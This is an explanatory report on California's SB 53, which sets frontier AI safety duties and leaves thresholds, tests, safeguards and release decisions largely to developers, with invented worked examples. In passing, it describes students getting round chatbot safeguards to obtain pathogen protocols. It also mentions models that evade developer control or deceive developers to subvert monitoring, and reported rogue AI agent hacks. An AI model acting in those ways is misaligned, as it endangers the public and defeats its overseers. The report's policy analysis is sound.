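# What California's SB 53 Leaves to AI Developers: Thresholds, Tests, Safeguards and Deployment

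## What does SB 53 require, and from whom?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. It requires the companies that build them to publish how they manage the risk of large-scale disasters, report certain accidents to the state, and let key employees raise safety concerns. According to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer by the policy research group Future of Privacy Forum, California was the first US state to enact a law specifically on frontier AI, the usual name for the most capable AI systems.

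In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by SB 53's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's bill record, *CA SB53* (2025). The Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025).

Between the two bills, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how California should implement the Act, explains that policymakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act early on thin evidence, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore leaves risk management to the companies, which hold much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose what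 they do, so that later laws can rest on better evidence.

### Which companies and which harms

The Act defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A foundation model is a *frontier model* if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, the developer counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A model first trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is therefore below the threshold, but another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring its total to 1.1 × 10^26 and make it a frontier model.

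A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun training a model and intends to use enough computing power to make it one. The status applies as soon as training starts, even if nothing has been released. A business that only rents access to another company's model and builds a product on it is not a frontier developer.

A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a common owner with it, so a small laboratory inside a rich group counts as large. A start-up that first passes $500 million in 2026 takes on the heavier duties in 2027. The threshold was $100 million until late in the legislative process. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's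 *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the hearing of 11 September 2025, lists the increase among the changes lawmakers made to address opposition.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the three definitions, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General change them by regulation.

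Most of the duties concern *catastrophic risk*, which is narrower than the everyday phrase. It means a foreseeable and material risk that something a developer does with a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or deploying it, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

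- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both harm on the scale of the casualty figures and one of the three kinds of conduct, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary presents them as if any one were enough. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a million small frauds that add up to $2 billion would not count. A cyberattack that a human hacker directs step by step, using the model as a tool, does not fit the second kind of conduct because a human oversees it. Expert help to a human who wants a biological weapon does fit the first. The Act also excludes harm from information available in substantially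 similar form outside a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and losses in the value of shares.

### Thresholds, evaluations, mitigations and deployment decisions

A biological example illustrates the small vocabulary that developers and lawmakers share for managing such risks. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used several chatbots to see whether a person without specialist training could get help causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had got round the chatbots' safeguards and had a list of four candidate pathogens, with protocols for making them and the names of DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. The exercise did not test whether anyone could follow the instructions in a laboratory, so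 the committee describes the danger as existing "at least in theory".

A developer that wants to guard against its next model helping people produce pathogens first picks a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which it will treat the model differently. For example, the threshold might be that the model lets a person with basic biology training produce a known pathogen that they could not have produced with a search engine and textbooks.

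Next, the developer needs an *evaluation*, a test of whether the model has reached that level. It could give the same planning task to two groups of novices, one with the model and one with only the internet, and have virologists grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The internet-only group matters legally as well as scientifically because the Act does not count information that is already public. A cheaper evaluation would ask the model written questions and compare its answers with those of experts, but this would be weaker evidence of what a novice could do with the model's help.

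If the model crosses the threshold, the developer applies *mitigations*, safeguards meant to reduce the risk. It can train the model to refuse such requests, run a second program that blocks dangerous answers, limit some functions to vetted laboratories, and protect the model's weights (its numerical parameters) from thieves, who could otherwise run a copy without the other safeguards.

The *deployment decision* comes last. The developer decides whether to release the model to everyone, release it to a few customers, or hold it back. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outside laboratory mainly for testing is not deployment, and neither is use by the developer's own staff, which the Act addresses separately.

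### The duties

Most of SB 53's obligations are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which Public.Law reproduces. Some apply to every frontier developer and others only to large ones.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | No duty | Write, publish, implement and comply with one |
| Transparency report | Basic facts at each deployment | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
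| Risk from internal use | No duty | Regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Nothing further |
| False or misleading statements | None about catastrophic risk or its management | None about compliance with the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No gag clauses, no retaliation, notice of rights | An anonymous internal channel |

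The Act centres on the *frontier AI framework*, a set of documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters. Four follow the sequence of the biological example: how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, how it applies mitigations, how it reviews both when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and how it uses third parties to check its assessments. The other six are how it uses national and international standards, secures unreleased model weights, responds to critical safety incidents, governs itself internally, revises the framework, and manages the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model bypasses the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with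 a justification within 30 days.

Developers must publish a *transparency report* before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They may include all this in the system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

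A developer may redact either kind of document where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Internal use matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing. The public does not see these summaries, which the Act exempts from California's public records law. Lawmakers also removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to the Assembly committee's list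 of late changes.

Incident reports go to the same office. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a *critical safety incident* to report it, and if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The term covers four events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, where death or bodily injury results;
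- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last category can occur without harming anyone, because lawmakers had limited the others to actual harm. The effect of these limits became clear within a year, when Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Act had not covered the hack by OpenAI's agents that summer.

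SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about following their frameworks. A statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances is exempt, even if it turns out to be wrong.

The last group of duties protects some employees who report problems. A *covered employee* is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop covered employees from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the violation or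 danger exists. If the employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates. The final amendments removed contractors from these protections, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised those amendments for narrowing eligibility. California's general whistleblower statute still applies to employees outside the covered group.

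For breaches by large developers, the Attorney General alone can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

### Procedural and substantive duties

Nearly everything in this list is a *procedural duty*, a duty to write, publish, report or follow a process, whatever level of safety results. A *substantive duty* requires the developer to reach a level of safety or care set by someone else. Speed limits and the maximum doses that regulators set for radiation workers are substantive. A rule that every haulage firm must publish its own speed policy and keep to it would be procedural, even if some firms chose very low speeds.

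Two developers whose new models give equal help with biological weapons could make opposite release decisions and both meet the duties above, provided each has published its framework, followed it and described its tests truthfully. One might set its threshold at the point where a model improves a novice's written plan, find that its model crosses it, and keep the model from the public. The other might set its threshold at the point where a model can guide a novice through the entire production of a pathogen, find that its model falls short, and release it. The Assembly committee wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures.

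The version of New York's RAISE Act that awaited the governor's signature in autumn 2025 contained a substantive rule. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have prohibited deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under such a rule, the second developer could not defend itself solely by showing that it had followed its own threshold, because a court would have to decide whether the risk was unreasonable. California's government has since moved in the same direction, though so far only in proposals. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a press release of 18 November, recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards.

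The legislature that passed SB 53 knew that transparency would not be enough. In its findings, which precede the operative text, it declared that everyone's safety would depend partly on whether developers take "due care" when they build and release their models, in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The Office of Emergency Services repeats the sentence on its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. None of the Act's operative sections requires developers to take this care.

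## Which safety decisions does SB 53 leave to the developer?

The first sentence of section 22757.12 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten matters. The section sets no minimum standard for these approaches, so the developer can choose a careful or careless one.

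Lawmakers set exact requirements in other parts of the section, such as the 30-day deadline for publishing a changed framework, but they set no numbers for thresholds, tests or safeguards. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads this as a deliberate move by Senator Wiener away from direct mandates on how companies operate.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made developers explain more. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, the bill then required a description "in specific detail" of each matter. Developers would have had to describe their testing procedures, how they judged whether their mitigations worked, and how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The enacted text contains none of these requirements. The July draft still left the choice of tests and safeguards to the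 company, so the later amendments mainly reduced what the public would learn about those choices.

There is a reasonable case for leaving these decisions to developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A statute that named a particular test in 2025 might require an obsolete one by 2027.

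Legislatures often deal with that problem by letting an agency fill in the details, but SB 53 gives no agency the power to say what a framework must contain. The only regulations it authorises would let the Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's. *Trust but Verify*, the study of how California should implement the Act, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state still has to make. The state could publish guidance on this, but only a court or new legislation could give a binding answer.

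The table sets out nine decisions that affect how safe a model is.

| Decision | What the Act provides | What the Act omits | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The framework describes how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds | Any level of dangerous ability | Developer |
| Test method | The developer assesses models against its thresholds and summarises the assessments | Type and length of test, comparison group, effort to draw out dangerous answers | Developer |
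| Pass mark | Thresholds may have several tiers | Any score or margin for error | Developer |
| Mitigation | The framework describes how the developer applies mitigations based on its results | Particular safeguards, and how much risk may remain | Developer |
| Outside evaluator | The framework describes the use of third parties, and the transparency report gives the extent of their involvement | A duty to hire one, and rules on independence or access | Developer |
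| Release | The framework describes how the developer reviews assessments and mitigations as part of the decision | Any result that rules out release | Developer |
| Internal use | The framework describes the same review for extensive internal use, and how the developer manages the risk | The meaning of "extensively", and any limit on use | Developer |
| Reporting schedule | Summaries of internal-use assessments go to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule | The contents of a summary, and the longest permissible interval | Developer, though a court could find its schedule unreasonable |
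| Framework update | The developer reviews the framework yearly and publishes material changes with a justification | State approval, and any bar on weakening the framework | Developer |

### Thresholds and tests

A framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". SB 53 thus specifies the purpose of a threshold but lets the company choose its level.

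A threshold can be a test score or a description in words, and most companies use words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies and noted that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the others, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. When a threshold is written in words, someone at the company has to decide whether a test result amounts to, say, "significant help" with a weapon.

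It is less clear whether a developer must have thresholds at all. The better reading is that a large developer must have thresholds and assess its models against them, but may choose any thresholds that serve the statutory purpose. The Act refers to thresholds that the developer uses, to mitigations based on the results of assessments, and to a transparency report that summarises those assessments. These provisions would have nothing to apply to if a developer had no thresholds and made no assessments. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, and "whether" suggests that a company could answer no. But the committee had used the same sentence in July about a different draft, and it fits the enacted text badly.

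The developer has even more freedom over tests. Subdivision (a) refers only to assessing and does not use the word "test". An assessment could be a controlled trial with dozens of novices, or a meeting at which three scientists discuss what the model can probably do. The developer also chooses when during training to assess a model, and whether to do so before or after teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. After that teaching, a model may score badly on a test of knowledge it still has because it refuses most of the questions.

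### Two firms and one test

In this invented example, two large developers, Alder and Birch, each build a frontier model and give it the same 200 written questions about producing a known pathogen. Alder's framework sets the threshold at 50% correct answers, and Birch's sets it at 80%. Each model answers 130 correctly, or 65%.

Alder's model has crossed its threshold, so Alder's framework calls for a program that blocks dangerous answers and a review by senior staff. The senior staff decide to give the model only to vetted laboratories until outside experts have tried and failed to bypass the program. Birch's model has not crossed its threshold, so Birch's framework calls for no extra safeguards. Birch's senior staff review the result and release the model to everyone.

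Both firms comply with section 22757.12. Each has described how it defines its threshold, assessed its model against it, and applied the mitigations its results called for, which in Birch's case were none. Each has reviewed the assessment before deciding on release, and each publishes a summary. The Attorney General could not cite any provision that makes 65% too high for an unrestricted release. If Alder released its model to everyone without the blocking program, it would breach its own framework and risk a penalty, even though Birch may lawfully release its model that way.

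Chance does not explain the difference between the firms. With 200 questions, the 95% margin of error around a score of 65% is about seven percentage points, so the result is well above one threshold and well below the other. With only 20 questions, the margin would be about 21 points, and the same model could have scored above or below either threshold by chance. The Act does not require developers to use a minimum number of questions or report the margin of error.

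The scoring method can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose Birch lets its model try each question five times and counts any success as a correct answer. The score might then rise to 168 out of 200, or 84%, and Birch's model would cross its threshold too. An 80% threshold with five attempts could be as strict as a 50% threshold with one. Birch is required to use the five-attempt method only if its own framework specifies it. A reader who knows the two thresholds but not the scoring rules cannot tell which firm is more cautious.

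That reader may not learn the scores either. Under subdivision (c), a large developer's transparency report must include *summaries* of its assessments and their results. Birch could argue that "the model did not reach our threshold for biological risk" is a summary of a result. The legislature called for "standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, which weighs against that reading, but subdivision (c) prescribes no units, scale or format. The report also covers only assessments made under the developer's framework, so a framework with fewer assessments leads to a shorter report.

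The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that model cards, the documents in which companies usually make these disclosures, vary so widely in depth that some models can falsely appear safer than others. SB 53 makes such disclosures compulsory for large developers but does not make them comparable. It encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their transparency reports.

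### Safeguards, security and release

Developers must describe how they apply mitigations "based on the results" of their assessments. Their frameworks must therefore connect safeguards to test results, but the connection can be weak. One company might respond to a crossed threshold by restricting the model to vetted customers, and another by adding a line to the terms of use that forbids building weapons.

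The Act comes closest to setting a standard for safeguards when it requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" as part of its decision to deploy a model. "Adequacy" implies that some safeguards are not good enough, but the Act never defines the term and the duty is to describe the review, so the developer decides what counts as adequate. A developer might ask whether its safeguards would stop a trained biologist who spends a month trying to get around them, or only whether they would stop a curious teenager.

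If a deployment would pose a catastrophic risk, the July draft would have required the developer to publish its reasons for going ahead, how it reached the decision, and the limitations of the assessments it relied on. The enacted law does not require this explanation in the transparency report. A developer must publish the report by the time it deploys the model but can do both at once, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to examine the results before the public can use the model. The review described in subdivision (a) does not depend on whether any result could legally oblige a developer to hold a model back.

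The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or the company's own staff, but only for unreleased weights. It does not have to name the kind of attacker these practices should withstand, so a company could prepare for an opportunistic thief and make no plans for a foreign intelligence service. The Act also does not link security to the thresholds, so a developer may give a model that could help to build a weapon no more protection than one that could not.

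Developers also influence how often they must report. A modified model needs a new transparency report only if the modification is substantial, and the framework must explain how the company decides that. Birch might treat a change as substantial only if it adds at least 20% to the computing power used in training. A small round of fine-tuning on laboratory manuals could then make its model much better at biology without triggering a new report. The Attorney General could argue that Birch's definition departs too far from the meaning of "substantially", but the Act does not define the word.

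### Outside evaluators

A developer must cover its use of outside evaluators in both its framework and its transparency reports, but it can truthfully report that it used none. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state laws with international rules, also interprets the final text as making outside checks optional and requiring only disclosure of whether the developer used them.

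According to CSIS, lawmakers in July 2025 added a requirement that developers hire a third-party auditor, but removed it from the final text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the requirement as an annual audit, starting in 2030, of whether a company complied with its own protocol. An auditor at Birch would therefore have checked that the firm ran its test and applied its 80% threshold, but would have had no reason to object to the threshold itself.

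A different provision in the July draft would have required developers to disclose more about outside testing. For each third party that assessed a model under contract, the developer would have had to publish the results, how much access the assessor had before deployment and for how long, whether it was independent, and any limits the company placed on what it could tell the public or the government. Without this information, readers who learn only that an outside firm "was involved" can't tell whether it had six weeks of unrestricted testing or one afternoon with a finished product.

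SB 53 does not require an outside check, so the company that chooses a test is usually the only party that sees it run. This also affects enforcement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

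### Use inside the company

The framework must cover the risk from models that a company uses itself. Subdivision (d) also requires the company to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

"Any assessment" can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, a developer that assesses internal risk once a year has nothing to summarise in the other three quarters. On the broad reading, it must make a fresh assessment for each quarterly summary. The narrow reading fits the wording better, because a duty to summarise any assessment implies that one already exists, but the broad reading fits the purpose better, because a company may start using a much more capable model internally within a few months. On either reading, a company must still carry out assessments, because its framework must describe how it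 does so.

"Reasonable" is an unusual term in section 22757.12 because a court, not the developer, would have the final say on what it means. A court might well accept a summary every six months, but surely not one every five years. The final text is stricter here than the July draft, which let the developer set any schedule as long as it stated the interval in days. But the July draft would have required the developer to publish the assessments themselves on its website.

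SB 53 also lets developers decide what the summaries contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found little guidance on what specific information developers should give about models they use internally. It proposes four categories: what the model can do, how the company uses it, which safety mitigations apply, and who governs its use. SB 53 requires none of these by name. A one-page summary that reports no significant risk could meet subdivision (d) if it accurately reflects the underlying assessment.

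The framework must cover a review of safeguards before internal use only for models that the company uses "extensively", a word the Act does not define. A developer might apply that word only to models that most of its engineers use every day. A team of ten could then run hundreds of copies of a new model, with access to the company's own code, before any such review. The developer's general approach to internal risk would still apply to that team, but the developer writes that approach too.

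### The weakest framework that might comply

One way to measure the developer's freedom is to write the least demanding framework that could arguably satisfy the Act. The following one is invented and covers the ten matters in order:

- **Standards:** each year we read the main published standards and adopt any parts we find useful.
- **Thresholds:** a model is dangerous if it correctly answers all 50 questions in our biology test.
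- **Mitigations:** if a model crosses the threshold, we train it to refuse requests about weapons.
- **Deployment review:** before release, the chief executive reads the test result and confirms that the safeguards are adequate.
- **Third parties:** we do not currently use outside evaluators, but we reconsider this every year.
- **Updates:** we review this document every January and report on a modified model when we give it a new name.
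- **Security:** only staff with a password can reach unreleased weights.
- **Incidents:** the security team investigates incidents and reports them as the law requires.
- **Governance:** one manager confirms each year that staff followed this document.
- **Internal use:** we apply the biology test to models that we use internally once a year.

This framework would fit on one page. It must first meet the statutory definition of a framework, "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A statement of values would not meet it. A promise to judge every model case by case probably would not either, because a protocol is a procedure that exists before the case arises. A document that described committees but no testing would lack the technical part. The invented framework meets the definition because it contains a test, a response and a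 chain of responsibility. The definition requires protocols *to* mitigate risk, so they must be intended to mitigate it but need not succeed.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, and models that evade control. A biology test addresses only part of the first category. A developer whose framework ignored the rest would have to argue that its models posed no foreseeable and material risk of those kinds, which would be hard to defend for a frontier model that writes software well. The framework would therefore need thresholds for cyberattacks, other crimes, loss of control and the remaining kinds of weapon. It must also apply to the company's frontier models generally. The July draft let a developer explain how it excluded models that it considered safe, but the enacted text has no such provision.

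The Attorney General could also challenge the 100% threshold. A threshold has to identify whether a model has capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, and a model that answers 48 of 50 questions correctly may already be able to guide someone through making a pathogen. If the Attorney General could prove that, a threshold of 50 out of 50 would not meet the statute's requirement. This argument is the most promising way to limit how high a developer can set a threshold, and it would rule out absurd choices. It is much less likely to succeed against Birch's 80% threshold, because Birch could call experts to testify that a written test overstates what a novice can do in a laboratory.

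Birch could also rely on the words "foreseeable and material." Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year, far fewer than many ordinary products cause, but the attack would kill 20 times the statutory figure of 50. The Act does not say how probable a harm must be for the risk to be material, so reasonable people could disagree about whether this risk counts.

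The penalty section also makes a large developer liable for failing to publish a "compliant document", so publishing something under the title "framework" is not enough. A document that left out internal use would not be compliant. A harder case is a document that mentions all ten matters but reveals almost nothing about them, such as one that states only that the company "takes a risk-based approach to thresholds". The Attorney General could argue that this does not describe the company's approach. But "compliant" refers to requirements elsewhere in the chapter and adds none, so the Attorney General could use this argument to demand a fuller description but not a better threshold.

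Courts must also construe the Act liberally to carry out its purposes. Because the stated purpose is transparency, this clause gives the Attorney General a good argument that a framework must be detailed enough for a reader to predict what the company would do with a given result. By that standard, the invented framework's line about third parties would pass, because it is vague about the future but clear about the present. The line about adequate safeguards would fail, because nobody could tell from it what the chief executive considers adequate. A developer would reply that lawmakers struck out the words "in specific detail" and that a court should not restore them. Neither argument is clearly stronger, and no provision of the Act resolves the point.

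The first of the ten matters is how a company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Act does not name any standard, specify which should prevail when two conflict, or require a company to adopt the whole of one, though the Attorney General could argue that a company cannot describe how it incorporates standards if it incorporates none. Industry consensus is a circular measure because the large developers are the industry. If most of them used outside evaluators, a company that did not would at least have to address the practice, but it could explain why it had decided against it.

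To meet these objections, the invented framework would have to cover every kind of catastrophic risk, drop the perfect score, and explain what counts as adequate. It might then run to three or four pages and would still contain no outside evaluation, strong security or demanding threshold. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) reached a similar view of the Act as a whole. It scored the Act against ten principles of AI governance, including safety and accountability, found only partial or vague alignment, and called the regime "foundational but limited".

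### Why the finding on "due care" creates no duty

In SB 53, the legislature finds that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. This finding does not give a court the power to ask whether a careful company would have released a model that scored 65%, mainly because of where the finding appears in the bill and how it is worded. A critic of Birch might still cite it, since a court could ask that question if Birch owed due care.

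The finding is in section 1 of the bill, which records what the legislature "finds and declares". The duties are in later sections, which add provisions to California's codes and set out what a developer "shall" do. The finding contains no "shall". In it, the legislature wrote that safety "will depend" on due care, which is a prediction, so a company cannot violate it. The same sentence begins with the legislature's intent to create more transparency and continues with "but", which contrasts the transparency the Act would provide with the due care that safety would also need.

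The penalty section supports this reading. It lists four failings for which a large developer can be fined: not publishing or transmitting a compliant document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with its own framework. Careless development is not on the list, so a court would have to add a fifth failing to fine Birch for lack of due care.

Findings can still help a court interpret an unclear provision. The Attorney General could cite this one to argue that "adequacy of mitigations" means adequacy as a careful developer would judge it, and the liberal-construction clause would support that argument. However, the provision requires a company to describe how it reviews adequacy. A court might use the finding to require a more serious description of that review, but it would need some other source of law to hold that the safeguards themselves had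 to be adequate.

The Act allows for such a source, because its closing provisions state that its duties add to those under other law and do not relieve anyone of them. Birch could not defend itself against a negligence claim merely by pointing out that SB 53 allowed it to choose 80%. Whether Birch owes a duty of care depends on other law, which SB 53 neither creates nor displaces.

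## Is a developer bound by the framework it writes for itself?

SB 53 lets a large developer choose its own safety rules, but then requires it to follow them. If the company promises a safeguard in its framework and doesn't implement it, the state can seek a penalty, even if no other law requires that safeguard. The company can also rewrite its framework whenever it wants, and it no longer has to keep the promises it removes.

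### How a promise becomes a legal duty

The largest AI companies had safety policies before California required them. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, the major US developers promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow such policies, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to the policies. No law specifically required the companies to keep that promise.

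Section 22757.12 now requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Implementing a framework means setting up what it describes, such as a testing team or a monitoring program, and complying with it means following it every time it applies. Alder, the invented firm from the earlier example, promises that whenever a model scores above 50% on its biology test, it will run a program that blocks dangerous answers. If Alder builds the program but switches it off for one release to make the model faster, it has implemented its framework but failed to comply with it.

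Under section 22757.15, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" is liable for a civil penalty. The Attorney General would have to prove what the framework required and that the developer did not do it, but not that anyone was harmed, that a release was dangerous or that the developer was careless. Good faith is no defence, because the exception for good-faith statements applies only to the ban on false or misleading statements. A company that honestly misreads its own framework can therefore be liable for breaking it, though its honesty might reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

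The duty covers everything in the framework, including promises that go beyond the ten matters the Act lists. If Alder promises to have two outside laboratories test every model, it must do so, even though the Act requires no outside testing. A cautious lawyer would advise Alder to make that promise in a separate document.

Some sentences in a framework don't commit a company to anything. "We believe outside testing is valuable" is an opinion, and a company could publish it and never hire a tester. Descriptions of current practice are harder to classify. Suppose a company writes in its framework that two managers must approve access to model weights, and later lets one manager do it. A court would probably treat the described practice as a commitment, even if the company argued that it had only described what it was doing at the time, because the Act requires the company to describe its approach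 and then comply with the document.

### What a breach can cost

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Customers, competitors and victims cannot sue under the Act if a developer breaks its framework (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), although employees can sue over retaliation.

The penalty also applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer doesn't need a framework, and section 22757.15 doesn't apply if it publishes one voluntarily and then ignores it. Smaller developers have other duties under the Act, but the section sets no penalty for neglecting them. The state would have to rely on other law, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices.

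Section 22757.15 allows only monetary remedies, so a court cannot use it to make Alder switch the blocking program back on or withdraw the model. The Act's whistleblower provisions expressly authorise injunctions, so lawmakers could have provided for them here too.

For the largest developers, $1 million is very little. Reuters reported in August 2026, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about eight minutes.

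That revenue figure is not very reliable. It comes from one unnamed source, and it is annualised, meaning that a recent short period was scaled up to a full year. Revenue is also not profit. Even if the figure were twice the true one, the penalty would equal only about 16 minutes of revenue. Earlier in 2026, Gallagher gave a reported figure of nearly $20 billion, which would make the penalty about 26 minutes. For a developer that barely qualifies as large, with $500 million a year in revenue, it would be about 17.5 hours.

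A company tempted to skip a safeguard would compare the penalty with the possible gain. Suppose a company with $65 billion in yearly revenue could release a model a week earlier by skipping some tests, raising that week's revenue by 1%, or $12.5 million. If the state detected and penalised one such breach in five, at the maximum of $1 million each, the average penalty per breach would be $200,000. The heaviest penalties under the vetoed SB 1047 would have risen with the cost of training the model.

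### How many violations are there?

SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million "per violation" but does not define a violation. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) repeats the phrase without explaining how to count. Suppose Alder omits three safeguards that its framework requires and sells the model to 1,000 business customers for 30 days before restoring them. The maximum penalty depends on what a court counts:

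| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release | 1 | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Each missing safeguard | 3 | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| Each day | 30 | $30 million | 4 hours |
| Each customer | 1,000 | $1 billion | 5.6 days |

The text best supports counting violations by release or by missing safeguard, because the offence is failing to comply with the framework and each safeguard is a separate requirement. The Act does not provide that each day of a continuing breach is a new violation, and it does not mention customers. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that penalties could run into millions of dollars depending on the severity and duration of a breach. The Act mentions severity but not duration, so a longer breach would bring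 a larger penalty only if a court counted it as several violations or considered it more severe.

How a court counts violations can affect the total more than the amount of each penalty. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the state sought $2,500 per violation from each defendant when it sued OpenAI under other laws in November 2026. A court would have to find 400 of those violations by one defendant to reach $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could exceed that if the court counted every affected customer or computer system as a violation.

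### Wording that leaves room to manoeuvre

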